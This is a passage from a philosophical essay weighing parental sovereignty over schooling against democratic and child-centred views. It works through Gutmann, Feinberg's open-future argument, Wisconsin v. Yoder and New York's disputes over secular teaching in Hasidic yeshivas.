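The objection seems right on this point. Taken alone, the argument on pages 28 to 33 supports a required minimum and a ban on repression, but does not settle the rest. It would still rule out strict parental sovereignty, because the public could overrule parents who had neither abused nor neglected their child. The parents in the invented example could not leave out the two lessons they wanted to, but they could decide most of the others.

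### Howell's doubts about a common stake

Howell attacks the idea of conscious social reproduction itself. He finds it harmless but incomplete. Nobody wants to pass on the parts of society they think are not worth keeping, but people disagree about which parts those are, so someone has to decide. Gutmann gives the decision to citizens collectively, and Howell thinks she assumes without argument that they share a stake in it.

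Howell considers why people might care about the future. Self-interest gives us a reason to want accountants, cooks, bus drivers and civil neighbours, but only for as long as we expect to live. Altruism varies greatly from person to person. The most powerful motive is love of one's own children, which extends to their children and beyond, and people without children do not have it. Howell argues that political equality requires an equal say in decisions where everyone has a similar stake, but not where some have an enormous stake and many others have hardly any.

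Howell therefore proposes a "dispersed model", in which families and groups each work to preserve what they value most, and parents who put more effort into this have more influence over the future. Parents who teach their children at home would have the most influence. Howell says that others who find this unfair can have or adopt children themselves.

Gutmann's writings suggest an answer. Democracies do not usually allocate votes by how much people care. A man who never drives has the same vote on the roads budget as a lorry driver, because he has to live with the result and help pay for it. In the 1993 article, Gutmann rejects the idea of a "collective self" with interests of its own, and describes democracy as a way for separate individuals to share fairly in the goods and bads of living together. Her argument requires only that citizens have a claim to help govern what they will all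 live with, not that they care equally about the future. A childless woman of thirty will probably spend about fifty years living with the voters, jurors and nurses whom today's schools produce, so it seems excessive to require her to become a parent before she gets a say.

Howell also argues that supporting democratic government does not commit anyone to public control of any particular activity, and that Gutmann gives no argument connecting the two. Newspapers are an example in his favor, since most democrats are glad that the public does not run them. But Gutmann does try to make the connection in the later article, where she says that democratic government depends on democratic education for its full moral and political strength. A democracy gives its adults a great deal of freedom, which is less risky if they have learned to reason together. That is a good reason for the public to make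 sure that children learn this much, but it supports the required minimum better than it supports public control of everything else.

Howell is more persuasive on what classrooms can do. He argues that a child acquires a moral commitment by hearing reasons for a belief, acting on it and seeing what follows. The choices that would teach pupils most are their own and their parents', but no decent teacher would ask a class to discuss whose father has been unfaithful, while a family can discuss it. He supports this with a 1987 study by James Coleman and Thomas Hoffer, in which Catholic schools did better than public schools with similar pupils. The researchers credited close-knit communities, where the adults around a child know each other, and Howell reasons that a family is the clearest example. The study measured academic achievement, which he admits is an imperfect stand-in for moral commitment.

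Gutmann concedes part of this, since she doubts that schools are well suited to forming specific kinds of character. But *Supplement For Third Class* quotes her as saying that schools have "a much greater capacity than most parents" for teaching pupils to reason aloud about political disagreements. A class can argue about Hiroshima, for example, without involving anyone's parents. If both are right, parents should do most of the work of forming a child's conscience and schools should teach the child to argue with people whose consciences differ, which is roughly how Gutmann divides the work.

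Howell's last objection concerns duty. Gutmann imagines parents who complain that the schools are undermining their values, and has the authorities reply that the parents' alternative would deprive children of the chance to shape their society together, "the very chance that legitimates your own claim to educational authority". Howell calls this repressive, and he makes it sound worse than it is by inserting the words "centralized, state-controlled" into his quotation from Gutmann, who divides authority among several levels of government. But the reply works only against parents who claim authority as fellow citizens. It doesn't answer parents who believe, as Locke did, that God or nature gave them the duty to educate their child, because they never based their claim on that chance.

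Gutmann would have to reply to devout parents that they are still asking other citizens to recognise their authority in law and to enforce it against a child who may want to know more. Other citizens may reasonably set terms for doing so. Devout parents can accept this reply and still believe in the duty, although they may well think there should be few terms.

Both sides also need to be careful about appealing to consent. Gutmann's authorities tell dissenting parents that they were party to the collective decision, and defenders of public schooling may add that most people accept it. Harry Brighouse, a philosopher who writes on civic education, remarks that the mere fact that everyone could consent to a state is no credit to it if nobody does. But actual consent counts for less if the schools trained people to give it. Gutmann's safeguard is that children must learn to think critically about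 authority, including democratic authority, and this would also apply to a daughter who agrees with everything her parents taught her.

### Pennington's market alternative

Some critics would take schooling out of democratic control altogether. Mark Pennington's *Against Democratic Education* (2014) argues from market liberalism, the view that free exchange serves people better than collective decisions in most areas of life. He wants to remove the laws and structures that prevent market prices for schooling from emerging.

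Part of Pennington's argument is about knowledge and draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together information scattered among millions of people that no planner could collect. If a small school with an unusual way of teaching arithmetic can raise its fees and still fill its places, other schools learn that parents value what it does. When schooling is free and the state assigns most of the places, this signal is missing. Pennington does not think that everybody should pay for schooling. He notes that parents could still teach their children at home, and that they would make a better-informed choice if they could see the results of a real market.

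Pennington's claim is hard to test. He allows that some state systems do well, and suggests that high social trust may partly explain Sweden's record, but he says a market would do even better there. When studies of school choice find little or no improvement, he answers that most such reforms are nowhere near a real market, in which parents pay schools directly. The distinction is fair, and Friedman's vouchers would also fall short of a real market to some extent. But it leaves Pennington with few modern examples, and it lets him discount both the successes of state schooling and the failures of school choice.

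Gutmann agrees with market liberals that individuals are generally better judges of their own interests than groups are. But a father choosing a school is judging the interests of his daughter and of everyone she will later vote with, and the price he is willing to pay reflects only what he thinks her schooling is worth and how much money he has. Gutmann values democracy as the best way for a community to find out what it wants for itself and its children. A market can show which school's arithmetic lessons parents will pay for, but citizens who disagree about what they owe each other will have to talk about it.

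Pennington has a stronger objection to how far Gutmann's requirements extend. She suggests that being able to deliberate would be of limited value unless the state also secured enough well-paying jobs, preferably through a policy of full employment. Pennington replies that no state can guarantee this, because planners cannot obtain the knowledge they would need to create such jobs. Even if he is wrong about the economics, a sovereigntist can fairly cite Gutmann's passage as a warning that the public may begin by requiring a lesson on how laws are made and end with a much longer list of what citizens need. Gutmann's safeguard is that voters have to agree to each addition, but this may not reassure the invented parents much, since they are usually in the minority.

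## Whether parental authority serves the parent or the child

Locke thought parents hold their authority for the sake of the child, while Fried treated it as part of the parents' own freedom. The difference matters most when a school suits the parents better than it suits their child. They may not choose that school if they hold authority only for the child's sake, but perhaps they may if they hold it partly for their own.

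A child-centred theory justifies parental authority by the child's interests alone. A parent-centred theory justifies it by the parents' interests or freedom, and treats the child's interests as at most a limit on that authority. A dual-interest theory counts both. In *Origins and Departures*, Hall (2011) compares parents with governments. Liberals usually think a government's authority must serve the people it governs. Hall asks whether the same is true of parents, or whether parents' own interests count too, such as an interest in passing on their values.

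The right to raise a child also differs from the rights a parent has over her. A man may become a surgeon because he finds the work satisfying, but he may not choose his patients' operations for his own satisfaction. Similarly, a couple might have a claim to be parents because raising a child would enrich their lives, but they would still have to make decisions for the child's benefit.

Fried's argument, taken alone, is parent-centred. Its premises are that people have a right to form their own values and that this right extends to their children's values. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne, Matthew Clayton, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift and the political scientist Andrew Robinson accept something like the first premise for adults, but none relies on the second.

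### Who may raise a child

A parent can claim freedom in raising a child only if she has the right to raise that child. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), Vallentyne denies that biological parents have any special right to do so. He starts from a liberal view on which adults have rights over their own bodies and some duty to make each other's prospects in life more equal. He argues that children have the same rights, except that theirs protect their interests rather than their choices. On this view, a surgeon who performs a very beneficial operation on an unwilling four-year-old does not wrong her, though he would normally wrong an unwilling adult. A pointless operation would wrong her even if she agreed to it.

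Since a child has rights of her own, anyone who wants to control her upbringing needs a justification based mainly on her good. On Vallentyne's view, an adult gains the right to raise a child by claiming it and meeting two conditions:

1. The child must do at least as well as she would with nobody in charge of her, and other people must not suffer more from uncompensated wrongs that she commits.
2. The child must do at least as well as she would with anyone else who claims her and meets the first condition.

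Neither condition requires a biological tie to the child. Vallentyne expects biological parents to usually meet both, because they plausibly tend to look after their children better than strangers would. He would also put the burden of proof on anyone else who wanted the child. But parents who have this advantage have it because they are good for the child, not because they produced her.

Vallentyne considers an argument close to Fried's, that the right to raise one's offspring follows from the right to pursue one's own projects without interference. He replies that a man's profound interest in a relationship with a particular woman gives him no right to control who has access to her. The comparison counts against Fried because it shows that wanting a relationship with someone does not make control over her part of one's own freedom. But it doesn't show that the desire is irrelevant. Unlike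 the woman, a baby needs someone else to take charge of it, and it seems harsh to ignore how much the candidates for that role care about being chosen.

The harshness is clearest in the second condition, under which a couple who would be good parents could lose their newborn to a couple who would be slightly better. The better couple would often be the richer one. Vallentyne answers that this would rarely arise if everyone fulfilled their duties of equality, though he admits that they do not. He softens the view by allowing that rights over a child may be fairly permanent once somebody has them, since fewer good people would take on a child they could later lose to a better parent.

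On schooling, he writes that Amish parents may not prevent others from giving their child a high school education if equality entitles her to one. He does not say how much education equality requires, so it is unclear whether the invented parents could keep their daughter from learning how laws are made. But he also points out that dividing the rights over a child among several people, including state officials, may be best for her. A believer in parental sovereignty therefore has to explain why the people who should put a child to bed should also choose her lessons.

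Vallentyne's view supports Gutmann less than one might expect. He thinks control over a child must be justified almost entirely by its benefit to her, and he expects society to encourage good citizenship mainly through incentives and opportunities, such as school programmes. If lessons on government would not benefit a particular child, a purely child-centred theory gives the public little reason to insist that she take them.

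### Enrolling a child in a religion

Clayton thinks a man may not have his daughter baptised without her agreement, just as he may not have his neighbour baptised without the neighbour's. Most people think he may have his daughter baptised. Franklin-Hall (2019), in *What Parents May Teach their Children*, explains Clayton's reasoning before criticising it. Like Ebels-Duggan, Clayton starts from the political liberal's rule that a government must be able to justify its power to all reasonable citizens. Parents' power resembles a government's in that they can punish, the child cannot leave, and the effects last for life. Clayton concludes that parents should follow a similar rule and not raise a child on grounds that she might reasonably reject as an adult.

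Clayton would let parents tell a child what they believe, and he wants them to teach her to be fair and to reason about how to live. But he thinks they should not enrol her in a church or try to make her a believer. He considers this a moral duty, not a legal one, because enforcing it would require intolerable surveillance of families. Most liberals ask much less of parents. Even Joel Feinberg, the philosopher who argued for a child's right to an open future, expected parents to make every reasonable effort to pass on their values.

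Clayton answers the objection that a small child has no religious views for her parents to override. He replies that she will later be an adult who can look back on her upbringing and reject the reasons for it. He thinks a right to leave the church when she grows up is not enough, because she should also have had the choice of whether to join. He adds that leaving may be painful, since it can feel like betraying her parents.

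Clayton uses Fried's first premise against his second. If people have a right to form their own values, the daughter has it too, and her father cannot treat her right as part of his own. Fried could hardly deny her that right without weakening his own case.

Franklin-Hall objects that no upbringing is neutral. He has seen preschool children in Manhattan take an interest in the relative size of their apartments because adults remark on such things when they visit each other. Parents can foresee that a child will pick up some values without being taught and will adopt others only if somebody teaches them. She might reasonably reject either kind as an adult. Moral teaching raises a similar problem, because a child who is told to be fair soon asks why. An answer about God or human dignity will be controversial, and Franklin-Hall doubts that a small child could make much sense of being told that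 reasonable people disagree about the reason.

He is right that there is no neutral upbringing, but some upbringings are easier to leave than others. A girl can lose interest in large apartments without upsetting anyone, but if she stops believing, she may lose her parents' approval and most of her friends. This part of Clayton's argument holds, but it is an objection to making a faith very hard to leave, and plenty of parents have a child baptised without doing that.

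Clayton's rule would count against a school meant to make the hypothetical parents' daughter a believer. In reply, Franklin-Hall defends her parents' teaching her their religion as true, but not their keeping her from hearing about other religions.

### What family life needs

Brighouse and Swift begin by asking why children should have parents at all, when well-run institutions could feed and clothe them. They answer in *Family Values* (2014) that people need what they call "familial relationship goods". They argue that a child needs a few particular adults who love her and have authority over her, because she learns self-control and empathy from people she loves and wants to resemble. A state employee who looked up the bedtime story in an official manual could not take their place. Swift applies the theory to faith and schooling in *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion*.

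Adults also gain from the relationship. Swift imagines robots that could raise children slightly better than people can, and suggests that we could still reasonably refuse to ban parenting because it contributes so much to so many lives. In *Parents' Rights* (2006), an online discussion of a paper he had written with Swift, Brighouse similarly concluded that a state would violate parents' rights by moving their children to better homes, even if it acted only for the children's good. Both disagree directly with Vallentyne, and they seem right to. A good mother has a complaint if officials take her son away because someone else would raise him slightly better.

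Brighouse and Swift hold a dual-interest theory of who may be a parent, but the theory gives parents no extra power over the child. In Swift's view, parenting is specially valuable to adults because they serve a child's interests within a loving relationship. Parents therefore have only the rights they need to provide that relationship.

Swift admits that his account may seem too good to be true, because it leaves so little room for conflict between parent and child. A devout father might say that he values parenthood for the chance to pass on his faith. Swift replies that this makes the child a means to her father's purposes and cannot explain why he should raise her if someone else would do it better. The father could answer that nobody who failed to teach her the truth would be raising her better. They would then be disagreeing about religion and the value of independent judgment, which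 a theory of the family cannot settle.

Swift cites Fried among those who base parents' right over their children's religion on the parents' own religious freedom. Swift rejects this and appeals instead to the child's need to know her parents. Parents may say grace at supper, take her to church so that she sees what matters to them, and hope that she comes to believe. But they may not use their authority to guide her towards belief, even if she remains able to judge for herself. Swift thinks weekly attendance for many years goes beyond introducing her to their faith. He treats morality differently and says parents should deliberately teach a child to be honest and to regard other people as equals.

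Sharing a faith with a child is hard to distinguish from steering the child towards it. Two fathers may sit in the same pew with their daughters, one hoping that his daughter will believe and the other intending it. By this distinction, only the second has done wrong. Swift accepts that the state should not police homes, but parents may struggle to tell which father they are. Brighouse drew an easier line in the 2006 discussion. He objected to parents who intend to block a child's ability to question her values later, but accepted much that looks like evangelism if they also help her to think critically. *What Justifies the Family*, a review of the 2014 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, likewise takes the book to require only some autonomy for the child.

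Schooling falls outside both kinds of sharing. Choosing a school is a deliberate decision, not part of the spontaneous life of a family, and the parents are not there for the lessons. Swift argues that a school should correct for the home instead of extending it, because loving parents influence a child so strongly. In his view, parents are entitled at most to have their child learn about their religion somewhere, without anyone directing her towards it. He concludes that a government would wrong no parent by banning all schools that steer children towards a faith. He adds that a mother may still be right to use such a school if the others near her are dangerous or very bad.

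The case against parental sovereignty does not require so strong a conclusion. Someone who finds a ban on religious schools excessive can let the hypothetical parents have a school that teaches their faith as true, without letting them omit the lessons on other religions.

### What the child gains from her parents' values

Clayton and Swift treat passing on a faith mainly as something parents want and children need protection from. Robinson (2017), in *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values*, argues that children also need their parents to pass it on. He notes that defenders of parents make the same mistake as their critics. Galston, for example, defends parents' expressive liberty as separate from their duty to the child. Robinson thinks the state should support parents' efforts for the child's sake.

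His evidence comes mostly from psychological studies of immigrant families. Berry and colleagues (2006) studied whether young people kept their family's culture and took part in the wider society. Those who identified with their parents' ethnic group tended to have better psychological health, which such studies measure by things like life satisfaction and self-esteem. In a survey of 12,386 young Americans, Martinez and Dukes (1997) found that those with a clear sense of their ethnic identity reported more self-esteem and purpose in life.

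These are correlations, and a contented child may be more willing to identify with her parents. Robinson also uses ethnic identity as a stand-in for parents' identities and, less confidently, their values, but a boy can be proud of his Chinese grandparents and still disagree with them about God. Identifying with both the parents' culture and the wider one was associated with doing well socially as well as psychologically, which is the most awkward finding for parental sovereignty. If the link is causal, it supports parents who pass on their way of life and schools that introduce children to the wider culture.

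Robinson also disputes Clayton's view of what makes values a person's own. Clayton wants people to choose their values, but Robinson thinks a person can inherit values and make them her own by thinking them over. He draws on the political theorist Shelley Burtt, who argues that a child with a definite identity can ask what it means to be that sort of person, and so learn to reason about her life. A child whose parents hold back from passing on their values will still pick up values elsewhere, perhaps from other children or advertising.

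Robinson adds that parents control their children's values less than liberals fear, because older children also learn from friends, neighbours and the media. This is less reassuring about parental sovereignty than about parents who use a mixed school, because parents who choose the school also choose many of their children's friends.

Robinson repairs Fried's argument but narrows it. He drops the claim that parental authority is an extension of the parents' own freedom, and instead defends letting parents shape a child's values on the grounds that this serves the child's interests. The resulting right is not absolute. Parents may not wall a child off from all contact with the outside world or teach her to obey someone without question, and they lose their rights if they abuse or neglect her. Robinson wants the state to be very cautious with groups such as the Amish, but also to use its power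 over education to ensure that their children keep some ability to choose another life.

He has good reason for the caution. In 1883, the Canadian prime minister John A. Macdonald called for withdrawing Indigenous children from their parents' influence and putting them in industrial schools, where they would acquire the habits of white men. The policy did harm that lasted for generations. This history is a reason to doubt that officials can easily tell when a minority's way of life is bad for its children. But teaching a girl about parliaments while she lives at home is very different from removing her from her family.

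### Whether intimacy requires control of schooling

A defender of parents can reply to Clayton and Swift that nobody can be close to a small child without passing on what they care about. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, whom Robinson quotes, based parents' rights of privacy and control on this closeness. In the 2006 discussion, a Catholic father named Michael Kremer told Brighouse that he could not take his children to Mass without teaching them the faith. They recite the Creed there every Sunday, and he thought it would be pointless to bring them just to watch their parents do something unexplained. Swift concedes that a parent who believes that unbelievers are damned may be unable to love her child openly without pressing the belief on him.

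The philosophers Sarah Hannan and Richard Vernon reply to Schoeman that we do not let adults control each other's values for the sake of intimacy. But adults become close by talking as equals, which a four-year-old cannot do. Her parents become close to her largely by doing things with her that they have chosen, which in some families include prayer. The defender of parental authority therefore seems to have the stronger argument about life at home.

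But closeness does not seem to require that the child keep agreeing with the parent. Robinson cites a study of mothers and daughters in Luxembourg in which the mothers' affection appeared not to depend on shared values. This is limited evidence, but it fits the experience of families who love each other and argue about religion.

The reply from intimacy is much weaker for schooling, because a morning lesson about parliaments does not interfere with family prayers that evening. The reply does give parents good grounds to complain about a school that mocks their faith, and Swift agrees that schools should not damage healthy family relationships. It also supports teaching at home better than choosing a school, because parents who teach at home spend those hours with their child. Even then, it explains why they might want to teach the lesson on other religions themselves, but not why they should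 be free to leave it out.

The child's age matters too. Swift discusses the view that a young child needs her school to reinforce what she hears at home so that she starts with a secure identity. He answers that other views will distress her only if her parents have already taught her too rigidly. This seems a little optimistic, because a six-year-old may be upset to learn that her teacher thinks her parents are wrong. Such distress is a reason to introduce some lessons later, but it doesn't justify cancelling them.

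By fifteen, the daughter may reason as well as many adults. *Special Agents* points out that parents still have authority over teenagers like her, and concludes that a lack of reasoning ability cannot fully justify it. The essay proposes instead that a child's values and long-term aims are still taking shape, so her parents connect her to a moral community that she cannot yet join as an independent member. This is a plausible reason for parents to keep some authority over a fifteen-year-old, but it would be an odd reason to keep her from learning what her neighbours believe or how they make the laws she will have to obey.

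## Whether parental control closes off a child's future

Gutmann and Clayton both defend a child by appealing to the adult she will become. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this idea its best-known form in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". He argued that parents can violate some of a person's rights years before she is old enough to use them.

Feinberg sorts rights by who can hold them. Children and adults both have a right not to be assaulted. Only adults have a right to practise the religion they choose, because using it takes judgement that small children lack. Children also have rights to food and care, since they depend on others for both. Feinberg adds "rights-in-trust", adult rights that others must keep safe until the child grows up. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby who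 cannot yet walk. Cutting off the baby's legs would violate, in advance, his right to walk down the street.

*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) quotes Feinberg's warning that an education for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably" a child's other options. Feinberg still let parents pass on their own values but, as Franklin-Hall reads him, only if they allowed the child to meet outside influences at school. A believer in parental sovereignty has to reject that condition because it applies whether or not the parents agree.

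### Whether the right follows from adult freedom

Millum argues that we can't work out parents' duties from a list of adult freedoms by treating each freedom as having a child's version held in trust. Such a method would help because people disagree bitterly about what parents owe their children, but largely agree that adults may worship, work, marry and speak as they like.

Respecting an adult's freedom means respecting what she decides now. In Millum's example, Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen. If he says yes today, she has permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A small child has made no decision about religion, so there is no decision to respect yet. The fact that she will decide later does not by itself make it wrong for her parents to decide now.

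A defender of Feinberg might compare such parents to a trustee who spends a girl's inheritance the week before she turns eighteen. The trustee has wronged her, even though she did not yet have access to the money. But the comparison assumes what it should prove, because someone had already set the money aside for her, and the dispute is about whether anyone owes a child a set of options in the same way.

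The example of the baby is misleading too. Cutting off his legs would injure him now, and would be wrong even if he were never going to walk. It would also destroy a capacity, whereas most disputes about schooling concern skills and opportunities. Millum accepts that children have a claim to develop the capacity to think and choose, but denies that this entitles them to any particular set of options, just as the right to own property doesn't entitle anyone to a house.

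Millum adds that adults may try to change each other's minds, so a father who persuades his daughter of his faith does not violate in advance any freedom she will have as an adult. It would be different if he brainwashed her until she could not think for herself.

Millum's criticism weakens Feinberg's derivation more than it weakens his worry about closing off a child's future. If a woman finds at twenty that she can't do what she badly wants to do because of how her parents schooled her, her complaint needs an answer whether or not it follows from a list of adult freedoms.

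### Three ways to lose an option

A woman might fail to become a doctor because she never heard, as a girl, that women like her could be doctors, or because nobody taught her chemistry. Or she might have known about medicine and been good at chemistry, but going to medical school would have meant never seeing her mother again.

Ignorance is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, but it can involve more than not knowing that other options exist. LaFollette (1989), in *Freedom of Religion and Children*, writes that a person can choose only among options that she knows about and can consider seriously. The daughter of the invented religious parents surely knows that her neighbours worship differently, since her father tells her at supper that they are mistaken. But if that is all she ever hears about their faith, she can hardly consider it seriously.

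Missing skills take longer to make up than missing facts, and Millum points out that some skills are very hard to acquire unless a person starts in childhood. An adult can learn in an afternoon that other religions exist, but one who cannot read the country's language needs months or years of lessons before they can benefit from most others.

Schools can do even less to change how hard it is to leave a community. Franklin-Hall notes that political theorists disagree about what a right to leave requires, with Chandran Kukathas asking for little and Susan Moller Okin for much more. Almost every community in a free country respects the right if it requires only that nobody stops members from leaving. But if a young woman must realistically be able to manage outside, a community that leaves her without money, qualifications or friends elsewhere may violate it.

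Parental control may narrow a child's future partly by shaping what the child believes. Shulman (2012), in *Who Owns the Soul of the Child?*, describes Betty Simmons, a nine-year-old Jehovah's Witness who handed out religious literature with her aunt on the streets of Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1941. Betty loved the work, and believed she would face everlasting destruction at Armageddon if she failed to do it. The judges who heard her aunt's case assumed that Betty wanted to preach, but Shulman doubts that a child with that belief was free to want anything else. His doubt seems reasonable for a nine-year-old, but it would be too broad if applied to everyone who believes in damnation, because many adults come to that belief after considering others.

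### The Amish parents' claim

The classic test of these ideas is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which Feinberg discussed in his essay. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy lived in Green County, Wisconsin, and belonged to Amish churches, whose members keep apart from modern society and live mainly by farming. They stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. State law required attendance until sixteen, so the dispute was about one or two years of high school. The county court convicted the three men and fined them five dollars each.

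Before the trial, their lawyer proposed a compromise that Pennsylvania already used. Amish teenagers there spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school, where an Amish teacher taught them English, mathematics, health and social studies. For the rest of the week they worked at home and kept a journal. Wisconsin's superintendent refused because he did not consider the arrangement "substantially equivalent" to what local schools offered.

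The parents did not object to schooling in general. They wanted their children to be able to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders, and all three children had finished eight grades of public school. But they said high school taught competition and worldly success, and took teenagers away from the community at the age when they should be learning Amish work and preparing for adult baptism. They believed that sending the children to high school would endanger their own salvation as well as the children's, and Wisconsin accepted that they were sincere. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could do Amish children great psychological harm and would eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community as it then existed.

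### Why the parents won

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, agreed that states may require education. But he held that a state may seriously burden religious practice only to serve an interest "of the highest order" that it cannot serve in another way. The burden here was severe because the parents had to disobey their faith, leave the state or face prosecution.

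Wisconsin argued that citizens need education to take part in politics and to support themselves. Burger accepted both points but thought one or two more years of school would add very little for these particular children. In a study by Hostetler, Amish eighth-graders had done about as well as other children in basic skills. Nobody knew of any Amish person in the county who had committed a crime, received public assistance or been unemployed.

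The state next argued, much as Feinberg did, that some Amish children would leave the community and be badly prepared for life outside it. Burger called this "highly speculative". Wisconsin had produced no specific evidence to show how many left or that they became burdens on society, and he expected employers to value their reliability and willingness to work.

This does not fully answer the argument. Burger asked whether someone who left would be a burden on other people, while Feinberg's concern is what that person could still become. A man might work steadily as a farmhand all his life and never need public support, although with more schooling he would have been an engineer. Burger's evidence of Amish success was also mostly about people who had stayed and had the community's farms and families to support them.

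Burger was more persuasive when he turned to religion. If the state could "save" a child from her Amish parents with two more years of school, he wrote, it would largely influence, and might even decide, her religious future. This worry is serious when the parents' own experts say the schooling could destroy their church.

He also kept the ruling narrow. Parents who rejected modern values on philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, could not claim the exemption. The Amish could point to three centuries of history, and Burger doubted that many other groups could do the same. States could still set reasonable standards for the vocational training that Amish teenagers received at home. The decision therefore gave these parents much less than sovereignty, since it exempted them only from the last part of compulsory schooling, and only on religious grounds.

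Justice Byron White joined the majority but found the question close. Some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, he wrote, and the state had a legitimate interest in giving them an option other than the life they had known. He would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. He sided with them partly because Wisconsin had not shown that children who left after eighth grade would be unable to acquire academic skills later.

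According to Bandman, Feinberg sided with White because he thought two years mattered little to the child and might be crucial to the sect's survival. Bandman finds this surprising from someone who wanted children to have as many opportunities as possible, and asks how many pupils who leave after eighth grade ever return to their studies. If very few do, those two years matter much more than White and Feinberg supposed.

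### Douglas and the children's wishes

Justice William Douglas dissented in part. In *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?*, Buss describes his opinion as a challenge to the Court's focus on parents' rights. Douglas argued that the children's future was at stake, and that a child who wanted to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition. He thought that at fourteen or fifteen the children were mature enough for a court to ask their views. Judges in custody cases regularly listened to much younger children.

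Frieda Yoder had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas voted with the majority on her father's case. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy about their own views, so he dissented on their fathers' cases and wanted new hearings. He added that it would not be hard to ask every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin, since a 1968 survey had found only 256 of them.

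Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and had never claimed that the parents were keeping a child out of school against her will. The U.S. Supreme Court majority therefore expressly declined to decide what should happen if an Amish child wanted to go to high school and her parents objected. Bandman nevertheless writes that the Court denied Barbara a right to be heard about her education.

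Asking the children is a sensible minimum, and it would help a girl who already knows she wants to study. It would do less for a girl who has never met a scientist or a musician and doesn't think of becoming one. A courtroom is also a hard place for a child to disagree with her parents. If Frieda had said she wanted to go to high school, she would have helped the state convict her father.

### What the numbers of leavers can show

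The justices disagreed about how many young people left the Amish. Burger saw no specific evidence of losses, while White thought many left when they came of age. Douglas quoted Hostetler's finding that losses were small in some districts and considerable in others, with 30 per cent leaving one Pennsylvania church. Other observers had reported rates of up to 50 per cent. These figures are more than half a century old, and the most precise comes from a single church.

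Even good figures on how many Amish children leave would be hard to interpret, because defenders and critics of the Amish could each cite a high or a low rate as support. If half leave, leaving is evidently possible, but that half also needs an education for some other life. If hardly any leave, most may be happy where they are, or they may be unable to imagine or afford another life.

It would be more useful to know what happens to those who leave. A good study would compare their earnings, later education and family contact with those of people from similar farming districts who finished high school. It would still have a selection problem, because people who leave differ from those who stay. Some may be unusually able and others may have left after a quarrel, so their outcomes would not show how those who stayed would have managed if they had left.

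*Yoder* contains better evidence about the skills Amish children learned than about how hard it was to leave the community. Hostetler's test results suggest that eight grades had given the children the basics. The clearest sign that leaving was hard is that parents feared their church's censure if they sent a child to high school. An Amish father who privately wanted his daughter to go would have faced the same threat. Cohen-Almagor (2021), in *Can Group Rights Justify the Denial of Education to Adolescents?*, criticises the ruling and examines the power of the Amish community. That power matters because a ruling in favour of parents can also strengthen the church that puts pressure on them.

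### New York's Hasidic schools

The evidence from New York is more recent and mostly concerns missing skills. Secular teaching has long been disputed at the yeshivas, or religious schools, of the Hasidim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. According to JNS's *NYC must say publicly how it decides if yeshivahs are complying*, the state announced in 2023, after an eight-year investigation, that 18 of the 27 Hasidic schools it studied did not teach enough English, mathematics, science and social studies.

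For more than 130 years, New York law has required private schools to offer an education "substantially equivalent" to that of public schools, the same phrase that Wisconsin's superintendent used against the Amish. Since 2018 the state education department has been responsible for deciding whether a school meets that standard. City officials still investigate schools, but the state can reject their conclusions. In 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that made compliance easier by letting schools design exams and choose who accredits them. The law also delayed the deadline for yeshivas to comply by more than seven years, so a boy who was eleven at the time could finish school without ever benefiting from the standard.

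Defenders of the yeshivas also have evidence, from the Regents examinations that New York sets for secondary pupils. The Jewish Press (2026), a newspaper that has campaigned on the issue, obtained the results. Its 2018 investigation found that yeshivas had 19 of the top 20 private school scores in English. Several Brooklyn yeshivas averaged in the high 80s and 90s in English, while the borough's public schools averaged 58.4.

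Both sets of findings can be true. The state examined a group of Hasidic schools, whereas the newspaper's figures include only yeshivas that enter pupils for the examinations. A school that teaches little English has little reason to enter them. The newspaper also compares some of the best yeshivas with the average public school, and it acknowledges that the results may not reflect every yeshiva. The state's figure of 18 out of 27 is not an estimate for yeshivas in general either.

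Officials have not been open about how they judge these schools. In January 2020 The Jewish Press asked New York City for records of the legal standards it applied, including documents on what *Yoder* implied for yeshivas. An appeals court did not order their release until November 2026. Even parents who agreed that there should be a minimum standard could fairly object to one that the city would not fully explain.

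Inspections also cover only what a school teaches, so they don't show how its pupils fare after they leave. A graduate with poor English may earn a good living in a family business, while another who leaves the community at twenty may struggle to apply for an ordinary job. Researchers could follow graduates of the nine schools that the state did not fault and compare them with graduates of the other 18. But parents who pick a school with more secular teaching may differ from their neighbours in other ways that could also affect how their sons get on.

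Still, the finding is more troubling than the one in *Yoder*. Amish children had eight years of ordinary schooling and did about as well as their neighbours in the basics. If the state is right about the 18 schools, their pupils are missing some of the basics, which they would need to catch up later.

### Home schooling

Elizabeth Bartholet, a law professor at Harvard, proposes a presumptive ban on home schooling, under which parents would have to justify teaching a child at home. According to UnHerd, a British opinion site, she fears that abuse may go unseen and that some parents want to keep children away from ideas that would let them choose their own lives.

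What some parents want doesn't establish what most home-schooled children experience. The best evidence would come from adults who were home-schooled, but it is hard to collect. Researchers who recruit through home-schooling associations will hear mostly from families who are proud of the results, and those who recruit through support groups for people who left strict religious homes will hear mostly from the unhappy. Parents who teach at home may also be better educated or more devout than average, or have a child who was miserable at school. A fair comparison would therefore match home-schooled adults with people from similar families who went to school, or with their own siblings who did.

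The outcome researchers measure also matters. University attendance is some evidence of a person's skills but little evidence of whether they ever considered another way of life. A devout home-schooled woman might have an excellent degree and never have seriously considered leaving her church, and many women who went to ordinary schools have never seriously considered leaving theirs either.

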